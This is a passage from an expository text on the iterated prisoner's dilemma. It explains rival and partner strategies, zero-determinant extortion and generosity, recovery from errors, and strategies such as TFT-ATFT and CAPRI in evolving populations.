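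Duersch and colleagues call a strategy "essentially unbeatable" if no opponent's total lead over it can ever exceed the largest gap possible in a single round, which is 5 points here. Always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all meet this standard. A rival in the endless game need not meet it, because a finite loss does not change an average over infinitely many rounds. For example, a player who opens with cooperation and has pCD = 0.9, pDC = 0.1 and pDD = 0 is a rival at w = 0. Against always defect, this player cooperates for ten rounds on average before first defecting, and never makes up the resulting 50-point deficit. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper decided against averaging in *Unbeatable Imitation* (2010), an earlier version of their 2012 article, because they wanted to test imitation against an opponent who cares about even a finite lead.

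Tit-for-tat's protection also depends on the game having only two moves. It is essentially unbeatable in every symmetric two-player game with two moves, but not in every game with three. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows that tit-for-tat will copy their last move can beat it in every round after the first.

The table applies the conditions to the seven landmark strategies and to suspicious tit-for-tat.

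| Strategy | pDD | pCD + pDC | Rival at w = 0 | Rival at w above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Grim trigger | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | No | No |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| Generous tit-for-tat | q | 1 + q | No | No |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 2 | No | No |

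Win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver fail only because they cooperate after mutual defection, which lets always defect exploit them in every second round. At w = 0.01, where a game lasts 100 rounds on average, they finish about 251 points behind always defect, while tit-for-tat and grim trigger finish 5 points behind. None of the four is a rival at this w, but the first two can lose by about fifty times as much as the other two.

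### Winning matches and earning points

A strategy beats an opponent if it earns more than the opponent in the same match. A rival never loses a match, but it need not win any. Wins and losses don't determine how many points a strategy earns in total, as a small tournament shows. Four strategies play each other once at w = 0.01, with q = 1/3 for generous tit-for-tat. Each entry is the expected number of points over a whole match for the strategy on the left.

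| | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Generous tit-for-tat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | – | 104 | 104 | 236 | 444 |
| Tit-for-tat | 99 | – | 300 | 300 | 699 |
| Grim trigger | 99 | 300 | – | 300 | 699 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 66 | 300 | 300 | – | 666 |

Always defect finishes last despite winning all three of its matches, while tit-for-tat and grim trigger share first place without winning any. Even generous tit-for-tat, which loses to always defect by 170 points, finishes 222 points ahead of it overall.

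The result depends on which strategies take part. If two copies of always cooperate replace grim trigger and generous tit-for-tat, always defect again wins all its matches, but now it finishes first with 1,104 points. Tit-for-tat gets 699 and each copy of always cooperate gets 600. Pal and colleagues call trying to outscore the other player "a recipe for disaster" in cooperative dilemmas. That is true in the first tournament, where the other strategies retaliate, but not in the second, where two of always defect's three opponents never do.

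A player can build a lead by raising their own payoff or by lowering the opponent's, but lowering the opponent's payoff doesn't add to the player's own total. A rival is guaranteed an average of only 1 point a round, because the two players together receive at least 2 points in every round and the rival gets at least half of the overall sum. Conversely, a strategy can do well without outscoring any opponent, as tit-for-tat did when it had the highest average score in Axelrod's first tournament.

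Being a rival is also different from being a Nash equilibrium strategy. A rival never earns less than its opponent in the same match, while a Nash equilibrium strategy is one against which no opponent earns more than a copy of the strategy would. Suspicious tit-for-tat is a rival but not a Nash equilibrium strategy. At w = 0.01, a copy earns 1 point a round against it, while always cooperate earns 2.97. Always cooperate earns less than the 3.02 that suspicious tit-for-tat gets in their match, but an opponent who cares only about their own points would still prefer it to playing a copy.

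In the endless game, generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3 is a Nash equilibrium strategy but not a rival, while always defect is both.

### Is tit-for-tat really a rival?

The label "rival" describes a strategy's payoffs rather than its motives. Tit-for-tat is a rival in the endless game, even though it cooperates with anyone who cooperates. It is also what Hilbe and colleagues call "submissive", meaning that it never earns more than its opponent. A memory-one strategy is submissive when p0 = pCC = 1 and d(1 − pCD) + d(1 − pDC) ≤ 1, and tit-for-tat meets these conditions for every w. Because it is both submissive and a rival in the endless game, it draws with every opponent there.

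The best argument for the name "rival" is that no strategy can outscore every opponent. Any strategy draws with its own copy on average, and none can outscore always defect. The most a player can guarantee is therefore never to be outscored, and in the endless game tit-for-tat guarantees this just as always defect does. Requiring a rival to outscore at least some opponents would exclude tit-for-tat, even though no opponent can outscore it on average.

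This argument justifies the definition better than it justifies the word "rival". "Defensible" would suit tit-for-tat better, because the property limits how far the opponent can get ahead and doesn't imply that the player wants to get ahead. We can tell whether a rival strategy exploits others only by looking at its payoffs against particular opponents. Akin gives the example of an opponent who defects once and then always cooperates. Always defect and grim trigger both exploit this opponent in every later round, whereas tit-for-tat returns to cooperation.

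## Measuring degrees of generosity and extortion

"Partner" and "rival" are all-or-nothing labels. Always defect and tit-for-tat are both rivals in the endless game, but always defect can earn 5 points a round against a cooperator, while tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent. To measure such differences, we need to know how the two players' payoffs vary together as the opponent's strategy changes. The figures below are for the endless game (w = 0) unless stated otherwise.

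### The payoff region

Suppose one player keeps to a fixed strategy while the opponent tries every possible strategy. Each opposing strategy produces a pair of average payoffs, and the set of all these pairs is the fixed strategy's payoff region. If we plot the player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the opponent's on the vertical axis, every payoff region lies within the quadrilateral with corners (3, 3), (5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 5), which are the payoffs from the four possible results of a round.

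For generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3, the region is a triangle. An opponent who always cooperates reaches the corner at (3, 3), one who always defects reaches the corner at (0.67, 2.33), and one who alternates reaches the corner at (2.17, 3). No opponent can earn more than 3 points, so the strategy is a partner in the weak sense. But the top side of the triangle lies at a height of 3, so some opponents can earn 3 points while generous tit-for-tat earns less. Against a strict partner, an opponent can earn 3 points only if the partner does too.

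A rival's region must stay on or below the diagonal, where both players earn the same. The region for always defect is the line segment from (1, 1) to (5, 0). The region for grim trigger is the triangle with corners (1, 1), (3, 3) and (5, 0), and one of its sides lies on the diagonal.

McAvoy and Nowak (2019), in *Reactive learning strategies for iterated games*, showed how to compute the region when pCC, pCD, pDC and pDD all lie strictly between 0 and 1. It is a polygon with at most 11 corners. Each corner comes from a deterministic memory-one opponent, and opponents who randomise produce the other points in it. For their example strategy, with probabilities of about 0.79, 0.89, 0.47 and 0.08, the region is a hexagon because five of the 11 candidate points lie inside the shape formed by the other six.

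The smaller the region, the more control the player has over the result. McAvoy and Nowak also studied players who gradually adjust their chance of cooperating, based on the chance they last used and the opponent's latest move. Every memory-one strategy has a counterpart of this kind, whose region lies within the original strategy's region, so the counterpart of a rival is also a rival.

### How a player can force a line

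In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that a memory-one player can shrink the region to a line and choose many of its features. The player can enforce

own payoff − k = x · (opponent's payoff − k)

against every opponent. The baseline k is the payoff at which the two players are level, and the slope x is the number of points the player gains or loses for each point the opponent gains or loses.

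The quickest derivation uses Akin's identity, which holds for every opponent:

−(1 − pCC) vCC − (1 − pCD) vCD + pDC vDC + pDD vDD = 0.

The average payoffs are sums over the same four shares. The player can therefore work out (own payoff − k) − x(opponent's payoff − k) for each of the four states, multiply the results by a positive constant φ, and choose the probabilities so that these numbers become the coefficients in the identity. The identity then reads φ[(own average − k) − x(opponent's average − k)] = 0, which is the desired relation. Solving for the probabilities gives

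- pCC = 1 − φ(x − 1)(R − k)
- pCD = 1 − φ[x(T − k) + k − S]
- pDC = φ[T − k + x(k − S)]
- pDD = φ(x − 1)(k − P).

If x is above 1 and k lies between P and R, all four are valid probabilities as long as φ is small enough. φ doesn't affect the line, because it cancels out of the payoff relation. It only determines how readily the player changes its move. When φ is very small, the player nearly always repeats its last move.

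Press and Dyson derived these strategies differently, and the name "zero-determinant" comes from their derivation. They wrote any weighted sum of the two payoffs and a constant as a fraction whose numerator is the determinant of a four-by-four matrix. One column of the matrix depends only on the player's own strategy, and another holds the weighted payoffs. If the player chooses a strategy that makes these two columns equal, the determinant is zero, and so is the weighted sum.

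*The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies* (2022) writes the relation in the form used here and calls x the extortion factor. Other authors, including Hilbe and colleagues, use 1/x as the slope, so their value falls as x rises.

Subtracting the opponent's payoff from both sides of the relation shows who finishes ahead:

own payoff − opponent's payoff = (x − 1)(opponent's payoff − k).

When x is above 1, the player finishes ahead of opponents who earn more than k and behind opponents who earn less. Two copies of the strategy playing each other must each earn k.

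### Extortion: the baseline P

If k = P = 1, the player's surplus over the mutual defection payoff is always x times the opponent's. Press and Dyson called this extortion. The two payoffs can't both be below 1, so the extortioner never earns less than the opponent.

Their example has x = 3 and φ = 1/26, which gives the probabilities (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) for pCC, pCD, pDC and pDD. Against always cooperate, only CC and DC can occur. The extortioner switches from cooperation to defection with probability 2/13, or 4/26, and back with probability 7/26. It therefore cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds and defects in 4/11, and the average payoffs are

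- for the extortioner, 7/11 × 3 + 4/11 × 5 = 41/11, or 3.73;
- for always cooperate, 7/11 × 3 = 21/11, or 1.91.

The surpluses over 1 are 30/11 and 10/11, a ratio of three to one. Against always defect, both players end up defecting and earn 1 point each.

The extortioner is a rival, because pDD is 0 and pCD + pDC = 10/13, which is below 1. It isn't a partner, because it sometimes defects after mutual cooperation. It also isn't a Nash equilibrium strategy, because a copy of it earns 1 point a round against it, while a player who always cooperates earns 1.91.

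Unlike always defect, extortion gives the opponent an incentive to cooperate. Because x is positive, the opponent can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's even more, and its best reply is to cooperate in every round. In ten simulated runs, Press and Dyson let an opponent make small changes that improved its score against an extortioner with x = 5. Each run ended at the best possible scores for both players, 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for the opponent. Press and Dyson had no general proof that such an opponent always reaches the best possible scores, but many more runs gave the same result.

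An opponent who expects the extortioner to reconsider can also refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' payoffs in the hope of a better deal. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or reject. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) found that people do resist in this way.

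### Generosity: the baseline R

Moving the baseline to k = R = 3 reverses the result. Whenever the two players fall short of full cooperation, the player's payoff now drops below 3 by x times as much as the opponent's. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call these strategies generous. The two payoffs can't both exceed 3, so a generous player never finishes ahead of the opponent.

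With x = 2 and φ = 1/8, the formulas give (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4). Against always defect, only CD and DD can occur. The generous player stops cooperating with probability 7/8 and starts again with probability 1/4, so it cooperates in 2/9 of the rounds. The average payoffs are

- for the generous player, 2/9 × 0 + 7/9 × 1 = 7/9, or 0.78;
- for always defect, 2/9 × 5 + 7/9 × 1 = 17/9, or 1.89.

Compared with mutual cooperation, the generous player loses 20/9 points a round and the defector loses 10/9.

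This strategy is a partner in the strict sense. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, and both ⅔ pDC (0.67) and pDD (0.25) are below 1 − pCD (0.875). It fails the test for a rival because pDD is above 0, and a player who always defects finishes ahead of it.

The table shows how the two families change with x. The first pair of payoffs comes from an extortioner's match against always cooperate, and the second from a generous player's match against always defect.

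| Slope x | Extortioner | Always cooperate | Generous player | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 0.78 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 0.69 | 2.23 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 0.62 | 2.52 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 0.56 | 2.76 |
| Limit as x grows | 4.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 |

The extortionate and generous families meet at x = 1, where the baseline drops out and both players always earn the same. Tit-for-tat is the best-known strategy with this slope. As x grows, both extortionate and generous players give their opponents less reason to cooperate. At x = 10, an extortioner's opponent earns only 0.31 points more by always cooperating than by always defecting, and a generous player's opponent earns only 0.24 more.

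### Equalisers and the opening move

As x tends to infinity, the opponent's payoff approaches k whatever the opponent does, and the player becomes an equaliser. For example, (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) gives every opponent exactly 2 points a round. This strategy itself earns 3.67 a round against always cooperate but only 0.75 against always defect. Press and Dyson showed that an equaliser can fix the opponent's payoff at any value from P to R.

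Players can't fix their own payoff like this. To do so, they would have to choose coefficients proportional to own payoff − k. If the constant of proportionality is positive, k must be at least 3 to meet the condition on CC and at most 1 to meet the condition on DD. If it is negative, k must be at most 3 for CC and at least 5 for DC. That leaves only a constant of zero, which gives Repeat.

When the game can end, the identity includes the opening round, and the formulas for the probabilities include p0 and w. Hilbe and colleagues plot two strategies at w = 0.2 that respond to the last round identically, with probabilities (1, 1/8, 3/4, 0), and differ only in their opening move. Both have a slope of 2, but the one that opens with defection is an extortioner and the one that opens with cooperation is generous. The extortioner earns 3.5 points a round against always cooperate, which earns 2.25.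 The generous strategy earns 0.78 against always defect, which earns 1.89.

Hilbe and colleagues also proved that a player can never enforce more lines in a shorter game than in a longer one. A slope of exactly 1 is possible only at w = 0.

### What the scale leaves out

Few strategies force a line in this way. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a memory-one strategy satisfies Press and Dyson's formulas in the endless game only if

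3(1 − pCC) + 2pDC = 2(1 − pCD) + pDD.

Both worked examples pass this test, but of the seven landmark strategies only tit-for-tat does. A partner's pCD, pDC and pDD can take a range of values, as can a rival's pCC, pCD and pDC. The equation removes one degree of freedom in each case, so a partner or rival chosen at random almost never satisfies it.

Generous tit-for-tat fails the test for every q above 0. Stewart and Plotkin still count it as a zero-determinant strategy because they use the donation game, in which the corresponding equation always holds for strategies that react only to the opponent's last move. The same cooperation probabilities can therefore enforce a linear relationship between the players' payoffs in one game but not in another.

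Strategies that fail the test still have a baseline and a slope, but the payoff relation contains an extra term. Akin showed that this term depends on the share of rounds in which exactly one player cooperates. For generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3, the relation is

own payoff − 3 = 3(opponent's payoff − 3) − (vCD + vDC).

Generous tit-for-tat has a slope of 3, but it does not always lose three times as much as its opponent, relative to mutual cooperation. Against always defect, it loses 3.5 times as much. Against the alternator, it loses 0.83 points a round and the alternator loses nothing.

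The extra term also shows how far a cooperative strategy can depart from a line and still be a partner. Suppose pCC = 1 and φ is positive, and write the last term as −m(vCD + vDC). With these payoffs, Akin's conditions are then m ≤ 1 for a partner in the weak sense and m < 1 for one in the strict sense. The limit is 1 because a round with only one cooperator gives the two players 5 points in total, 1 less than mutual cooperation. Generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3 has m = 1, so it is exactly at the limit.

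*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that the definition of extortion requires a precise algebraic relationship between the probabilities. Rounding the worked extortioner to (0.85, 0.50, 0.27, 0) breaks this relationship, although the strategy still earns 3.71 against always cooperate, which earns 1.93. When we estimate the probabilities from behaviour, the size of the extra term is therefore more informative than whether the strategy passes the exact test.

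Always cooperate is more generous than any partner, since it never punishes defection, but it has no place on Stewart and Plotkin's scale of generosity. Its payoffs fall on a line from (3, 3) to (0, 5), but the slope is −1.5, so the opponent gains by making the player worse off. Akin uses "generous" more broadly, for any strategy with pCD and pDD above 0. This includes generous tit-for-tat and always cooperate, even though always cooperate gives opponents no reason to cooperate. It excludes Forgiver, which never cooperates right after being exploited.

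### One scale or two?

Among zero-determinant strategies, generosity and extortion look like opposites. Hilbe and colleagues proved that the generous strategies are exactly the zero-determinant partners that never finish ahead. With the usual payoffs, the extortioners are exactly the zero-determinant rivals that never earn more than P unless their opponent does too. Tit-for-tat lies between the two families in the endless game, so the strategies can seem to lie on a single scale from extortion through fairness to generosity.

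Some strategies in this family, however, are neither simply competitive nor simply generous. For example, a baseline of 2 (halfway between P and R), x = 2 and φ = 1/8 give the strategy (7/8, 0, 7/8, 1/8). It outscores always cooperate by 3.25 to 2.63, but loses to always defect by 0.89 to 1.44.

The table compares it with other strategies using four measures taken from their payoff regions.

| Strategy | Payoff against its copy | Most an opponent can earn | Opponent's largest lead | Strategy's largest lead |
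|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Generous example, k = 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.11 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3 | 3 | 2.50 | 5 |
| Grim trigger | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Middle example, k = 2 | 2 | 2.63 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Extortioner, k = 1 | 1 | 1.91 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

A partner in the weak sense needs a 3 in the first column and no more than 3 in the second. A rival needs a 0 in the third. No single ordering of the strategies reproduces both tests, because grim trigger passes both, always cooperate fails both, the generous example passes only the partner test, and the extortioner passes only the rival test.

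The last two columns don't form a single scale either. If generosity means letting an opponent get ahead and competitiveness means getting ahead oneself, then win-stay, lose-shift can be generous or competitive, depending on the opponent. It falls behind an opponent who always defects, but it scores 5 points a round against one who defects once and then always cooperates. Under the donation-game payoffs they use, Stewart and Plotkin classify it as a partner but not as generous.

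We should therefore treat generosity and competitiveness as separate properties. The baseline k combines them into one number only for strategies that force a line with x above 1. For other strategies, a single generosity score would not show whether the player protects cooperation, tolerates being behind, or both.

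## Strategies that are partners and rivals at once, and what mistakes do to them

In the endless game, tit-for-tat and grim trigger are partners and also rivals. Murase and Baek call a strategy with both properties a friendly rival. At w = 0, a memory-one strategy belongs to both classes if

p0 = pCC = 1, pDD = 0, pCD + pDC ≤ 1 and pCD < 1.

The first condition comes from the definition of a partner, and the others come from the definition of a rival. Together they guarantee the remaining limits for partners. Since pDD is zero and ⅔ pDC is at most ⅔(1 − pCD), pDD and ⅔ pDC are both below 1 − pCD, so the strategy is a partner even in the strict sense. The only deterministic strategies that meet the conditions are grim trigger (pCD = 0, pDC = 0) and tit-for-tat (pCD = 0, pDC = 1).

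Any rival that earns R against its copy is a friendly rival, however many rounds it remembers. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (Murase and Baek, 2020) gives a short proof for any number of players. With two players, the opponent never earns more than the rival, and their average payoffs add up to at most 2R, so the opponent cannot earn more than R. If the opponent earns exactly R, so does the rival. This argument doesn't depend on the exact payoffs, so a friendly rival remains one when they change, whereas an ordinary partner may stop being a partner.

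No strategy is a friendly rival when w is above 0, because a partner must cooperate in the first round and a rival must defect. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger come very close to being friendly rivals in a long game, since they never fall more than 5 points behind their opponent.

### One mistake between two copies

Execution errors do far more damage. Suppose two copies of a strategy are cooperating, and one defects by mistake. The table shows what happens next if neither makes another mistake. The move of the player who made the mistake is written first. The last column gives each copy's average payoff over an endless game in which mistakes keep happening but are very rare.

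| Strategy | The mistake and the rounds after it | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | DC, CD, DC, CD, … | 2.25 |
| Forgiver | DC, CD, DC, CD, … | 2.75 |
| Grim trigger | DC, DD, DD, DD, … | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | DC, DD, CC, CC, … | 3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | DC, CD, … until one player forgives | 3 |

After a mistake, two copies of tit-for-tat take turns exploiting each other until another one, which is equally likely to lead to mutual cooperation or mutual defection. In the long run, they spend a quarter of the rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection, and half alternating. Making mistakes rarer doesn't raise their average payoff, because only another mistake can end the alternation.

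Forgiver falls into the same alternation, but any second mistake ends it. If the player who was about to defect cooperates instead, both players are cooperating again at once. If the other player defects instead, both have defected, and because Forgiver cooperates after mutual defection, both cooperate in the next round. Two copies of Forgiver spend half of the rounds cooperating with each other and half alternating.

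Grim trigger recovers only if both players cooperate by mistake in the same round, so it spends almost the whole game in mutual defection. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates again two rounds after a mistake, and generous tit-for-tat does so after three rounds on average.

Murase and Baek call a strategy efficient if its average payoff against a copy of itself approaches R as mistakes become rarer. Both efficient strategies in the table sometimes cooperate after mutual defection, so neither is a rival.

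### Why one round of memory is not enough

This conflict affects every memory-one strategy, including those that randomise. If a rival always cooperates after mutual cooperation, and one of two copies has just exploited the other by mistake, the next round is CC with probability pCD × pDC and DD with probability (1 − pCD)(1 − pDC). The second probability exceeds the first by 1 − pCD − pDC, which is never negative for a rival. Both outcomes last until the next mistake, so over a long game the copies spend at least as many rounds in mutual defection as in mutual cooperation. Lowering pCC makes this worse. When mistakes are rare, no memory-one rival can earn more against its copy than the 2.25 points that tit-for-tat earns.

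A player who remembers only the last round can see that the opponent defected, but not why. The opponent may have made a mistake, may be attacking, or may be punishing the player's own earlier mistake. To be both a partner and a rival, the player must forgive mistakes and punish attacks, and, as Murase and Baek point out, must do so without knowing the opponent's intention. A player with a longer memory can see who defected first and whether the other player has already retaliated, but still can't see intentions.

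### Tit-for-tat combined with its opposite

Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, looked for strategies that meet three criteria:

- Efficiency: two copies earn an average that approaches R as the error probability approaches 0.
- Defensibility: without errors, no opponent can lead the player into a repeating cycle in which the opponent earns more, whatever the starting position.
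- Distinguishability: with rare errors, the strategy earns strictly more than always cooperate when the two meet.

The first two make a strategy a friendly rival. The third matters in evolving populations, because if a strategy and always cooperate earn the same against each other, always cooperate can spread by chance, and defectors can then exploit it.

No strategy with a memory of one round or less meets all three criteria. Of the 65,536 deterministic strategies that remember two rounds, four meet them, and these differ only in how they respond when both players defect by mistake at the same time. Yi and colleagues chose the one that also recovers from that double mistake. They named it TFT-ATFT because it combines tit-for-tat with anti-tit-for-tat, which does the opposite of the opponent's last move.

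A TFT-ATFT player normally plays tit-for-tat. After noticing a mistake of their own, they switch to anti-tit-for-tat, and they return to tit-for-tat once both players have cooperated or the opponent has exploited them twice in a row. If one of two copies defects by mistake, the rounds are

- for the player who made the mistake, D, D, C, C;
- for the other player, C, D, D, C.

The second defection is needed to avoid the alternating defections of tit-for-tat, which would begin if the first player cooperated right after the mistake, while the other was retaliating. Instead, both players defect in that round. The first player then cooperates while the other is still retaliating, and the other copies this cooperation one round later. Each player has exploited the other once, and both are cooperating again three rounds after the mistake.

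Only the player's own mistake sets off this procedure, so an opponent can't abuse it. An opponent who keeps defecting during the recovery can exploit the player twice before the player returns to tit-for-tat, and can't do so again unless the player makes another mistake.

The same procedure lets TFT-ATFT exploit always cooperate. After TFT-ATFT defects by mistake, it switches to anti-tit-for-tat and keeps defecting because its opponent keeps cooperating. This lasts until one of them makes another mistake. When mistakes are rare, TFT-ATFT spends a third of the rounds exploiting its opponent this way, so it averages 3.67 points a round while always cooperate averages 2.

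Yi and colleagues also added TFT-ATFT to a simulated population of all 16 deterministic memory-one strategies, in which strategies with higher payoffs became more common. With a 1% error probability, TFT-ATFT took over almost the whole population from 99.3% of 4,854 starting mixtures. They described this as a preliminary test, since none of the competitors remembered more than one round.

The strategy can also cope with a player who occasionally misreads the opponent's move, if this happens much less often than execution errors. Two copies whose memories disagree for a while may end up in mutual defection and then need an execution error to escape. The wait for one is about 1/(2e) rounds, where e is the chance that a player makes an execution error in a given round. At e = 0.01 that is 50 rounds, so the guarantee of full cooperation is meant for games much longer than that.

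### CAPRI

In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek extended the search to strategies that remember three rounds. Three rounds have 64 possible histories, so there are 2⁶⁴ deterministic strategies, or about 1.84 × 10¹⁹. That was too many to test one at a time, so they developed a method for judging many strategies together and ran it on a supercomputer.

To test defensibility, researchers treated each history as a point in a network. The strategy fixes the player's next move, but the opponent can cooperate or defect, so two links lead out of each point. A strategy is defensible if the network contains no loop in which the opponent exploits the player more often than the reverse. The test covers opponents with any length of memory, because they can only choose a path through the network.

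| Rounds remembered | Deterministic strategies | Friendly rivals | Friendly rivals that also exploit always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | about 1.84 × 10¹⁹ | 7,018,265,885,034 | 4,261,844,305,281 |

The strategies in the last column recover from a single mistake in 839 different ways. The most common way, which 21.3% of them use, takes two rounds. No way is faster, because the other player has to retaliate at least once to remain a rival.

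Murase and Baek picked out one strategy that recovers this fast because five rules are enough to describe it. It is called CAPRI, after the initials of the rules.

1. **Cooperate** after three rounds of mutual cooperation.
2. **Accept** punishment: after defecting by mistake, cooperate while the opponent retaliates.
3. **Punish** an opponent who breaks mutual cooperation by defecting once, then cooperate if they accept it.
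4. **Recover** cooperation when either player cooperates after mutual defection.
5. **Defect** in all other cases. (The "I" stands for "in all the other cases".)

Here is what happens when one of two CAPRI players defects by mistake.

| Round | Player who makes the mistake | Other player | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, by mistake | C, cooperate | 5 and 0 |
| 2 | C, accept | D, punish | 0 and 5 |
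| 3 | C, accept | C, punishment over | 3 and 3 |

Because of the mistake, each player earns 5 points in the first two rounds instead of 6. The mistake stays in their memory for two more rounds, during which they follow the second and third rules and keep cooperating.

If the first player had attacked on purpose and defected again in round 2, the other player would have kept defecting under CAPRI's fifth rule. To restore cooperation, the attacker would have to cooperate while the other player defects, which would give back the 5 points gained in round 1.

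Two mistakes close together can still end cooperation between copies. If both defect by mistake in the same round, the fifth rule applies to both, and they keep defecting until one cooperates by mistake. The fourth rule then restores mutual cooperation in the next round. Because breaking cooperation takes two mistakes and restoring it takes one, the share of rounds spent in mutual defection shrinks towards zero as mistakes become rarer. Murase and Baek later calculated that two copies of a closely related version of CAPRI fully cooperate 99.9% of the time when the error probability is 0.0001.

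Players who remember only two rounds can't recover this fast. To do so, they would have to cooperate both after exploiting the opponent and then accepting punishment, and after being exploited and then punishing. An opponent could take advantage of this by repeating D, D, C. The player would answer with C, C, D, and so be exploited twice for each time they exploited the opponent. If the player also cooperated after being exploited twice in a row, an opponent who always defects could exploit them forever. With a third round of memory, the player can tell whether the trouble began from mutual cooperation, so they can cooperate after recovering from a mistake and defect in the middle of such a cycle.

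CAPRI is much less friendly than it may seem from its rules. It cooperates after only 14 of the 64 possible histories, and Murase and Baek themselves compare it to grim trigger. It also needs an opponent that accepts punishment. If tit-for-tat defects by mistake against CAPRI, it then retaliates against CAPRI's punishment, and the two end up in mutual defection until CAPRI cooperates by mistake. When mistakes are rare, they spend about half of the game in mutual defection and each earn 2 points a round, less than tit-for-tat earns against a copy of itself.

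### CAPRI in evolving populations

Murase and Baek tested CAPRI in a simulated population whose members play each other and tend to copy those with higher payoffs. They used a donation game with a cost of 1. By default, the benefit was 3, the population had 50 members and the error probability was 0.001, and they varied these three values one at a time. New strategies entered one by one, ten million in each run. Nearly all came from a grid of 121 strategies that react only to the opponent's last move, and 1% were CAPRI.

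Without CAPRI, rivals did well when the benefit was low, the population was small, or errors were frequent, and partners did well otherwise. When CAPRI was available, it dominated under almost all conditions. It was less common in populations of two and at an error probability of 0.00001. At that error probability, partners were more common as a group, but CAPRI was still the most common single strategy.

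One reason for this success is that a single newcomer to a population of N friendly rivals has at most a 1/N chance of taking over, whatever its strategy. Its chance would be 1/N if it earned the same payoffs as everyone else and spread by luck alone. This limit holds for every population size, however strongly players favour higher payoffs.

The simulation is weaker evidence, because Murase and Baek supplied CAPRI ready-made and its competitors remembered at most one move. Their study of public-goods games was a harder test. They drew a billion random strategies with three rounds of memory and calculated each one's chance of taking over a population of ten players who all used the related version of CAPRI. No strategy had a chance above 1/10.

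In the same study, CAPRI still lost ground to efficient strategies when the population or the benefit was large. A strategy that defects only after mutual defection can earn as much as CAPRI and replace it by chance. Win-stay, lose-shift can't invade CAPRI directly, but it can invade the strategy that replaced it.

### Populations divided into groups

In *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2023) drew new strategies at random from all deterministic strategies with up to three rounds of memory, and no longer supplied any friendly rivals themselves. They drew the memory length first, because otherwise strategies with short memories, such as tit-for-tat, would almost never have appeared. The game was again a donation game, with an error probability of one in a million.

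When everyone in a population played everyone else, friendly rivals made up only about a thousandth of it, which was far more than their share of all strategies but too little to matter. Large populations with a high benefit favoured efficient strategies, while small populations or a low benefit favoured ordinary rivals. In either case, a strategy only had to be good at one of the two tasks.

The result changed in a population divided into 1,000 groups of two, where players played only within their group but sometimes copied a member of another group. With one round of memory, rivals such as always defect coexisted with win-stay, lose-shift, as *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022) had already found. Defectors copied win-stay, lose-shift from other groups because it earned more there, but a player who switched to it then lost to the defector in their own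 group, and the strategy soon disappeared from that group.

With three rounds of memory, cooperation rose to nearly 100%, even when the benefit of cooperating was low. A friendly rival scores well enough against copies of itself that other groups imitate it, and a defector in its own group can't outscore it.

This dominance depended on how often new strategies appeared. Friendly rivals prevailed when new random strategies made up more than roughly 1/1,000 of the strategies entering a group from outside, and other efficient strategies replaced them when the share was lower. With 100 groups, the threshold was roughly 1/100. Frequent newcomers help friendly rivals because many newcomers are rivals, which drive out the efficient but exploitable strategies that might otherwise replace them by chance. Murase and Baek concede that such a rate may look unusually high, but argue that people experiment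 with new behaviour more often than genes mutate.

### Memory and learning

About one in 8,000 strategies with two rounds of memory is a friendly rival, compared with one in 2.6 million with three. Longer memory allows more friendly rivals but makes them harder to find by chance. Murase and Baek see little reason to go beyond three rounds in a two-player game. Their simulations also don't penalise strategies for using more memory. Such a penalty would favour ordinary rivals, many of which need very little memory.

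They argue that their version of CAPRI for larger groups takes only modest mental effort, because it relies mostly on the players' last moves and on who has defected more often. It still needs a longer history as the group grows. With n players it uses the last 2n − 1 rounds, and any friendly rival needs at least n.

Finding such a strategy by learning is a separate problem. In *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Ueda (2021) considered two players who take turns learning the best reply to each other's current strategy. They can settle on a shared strategy only if it is the best reply to itself after every possible history, including histories that arise only through mistakes. Among deterministic memory-one strategies, only grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift and always defect can meet this condition.

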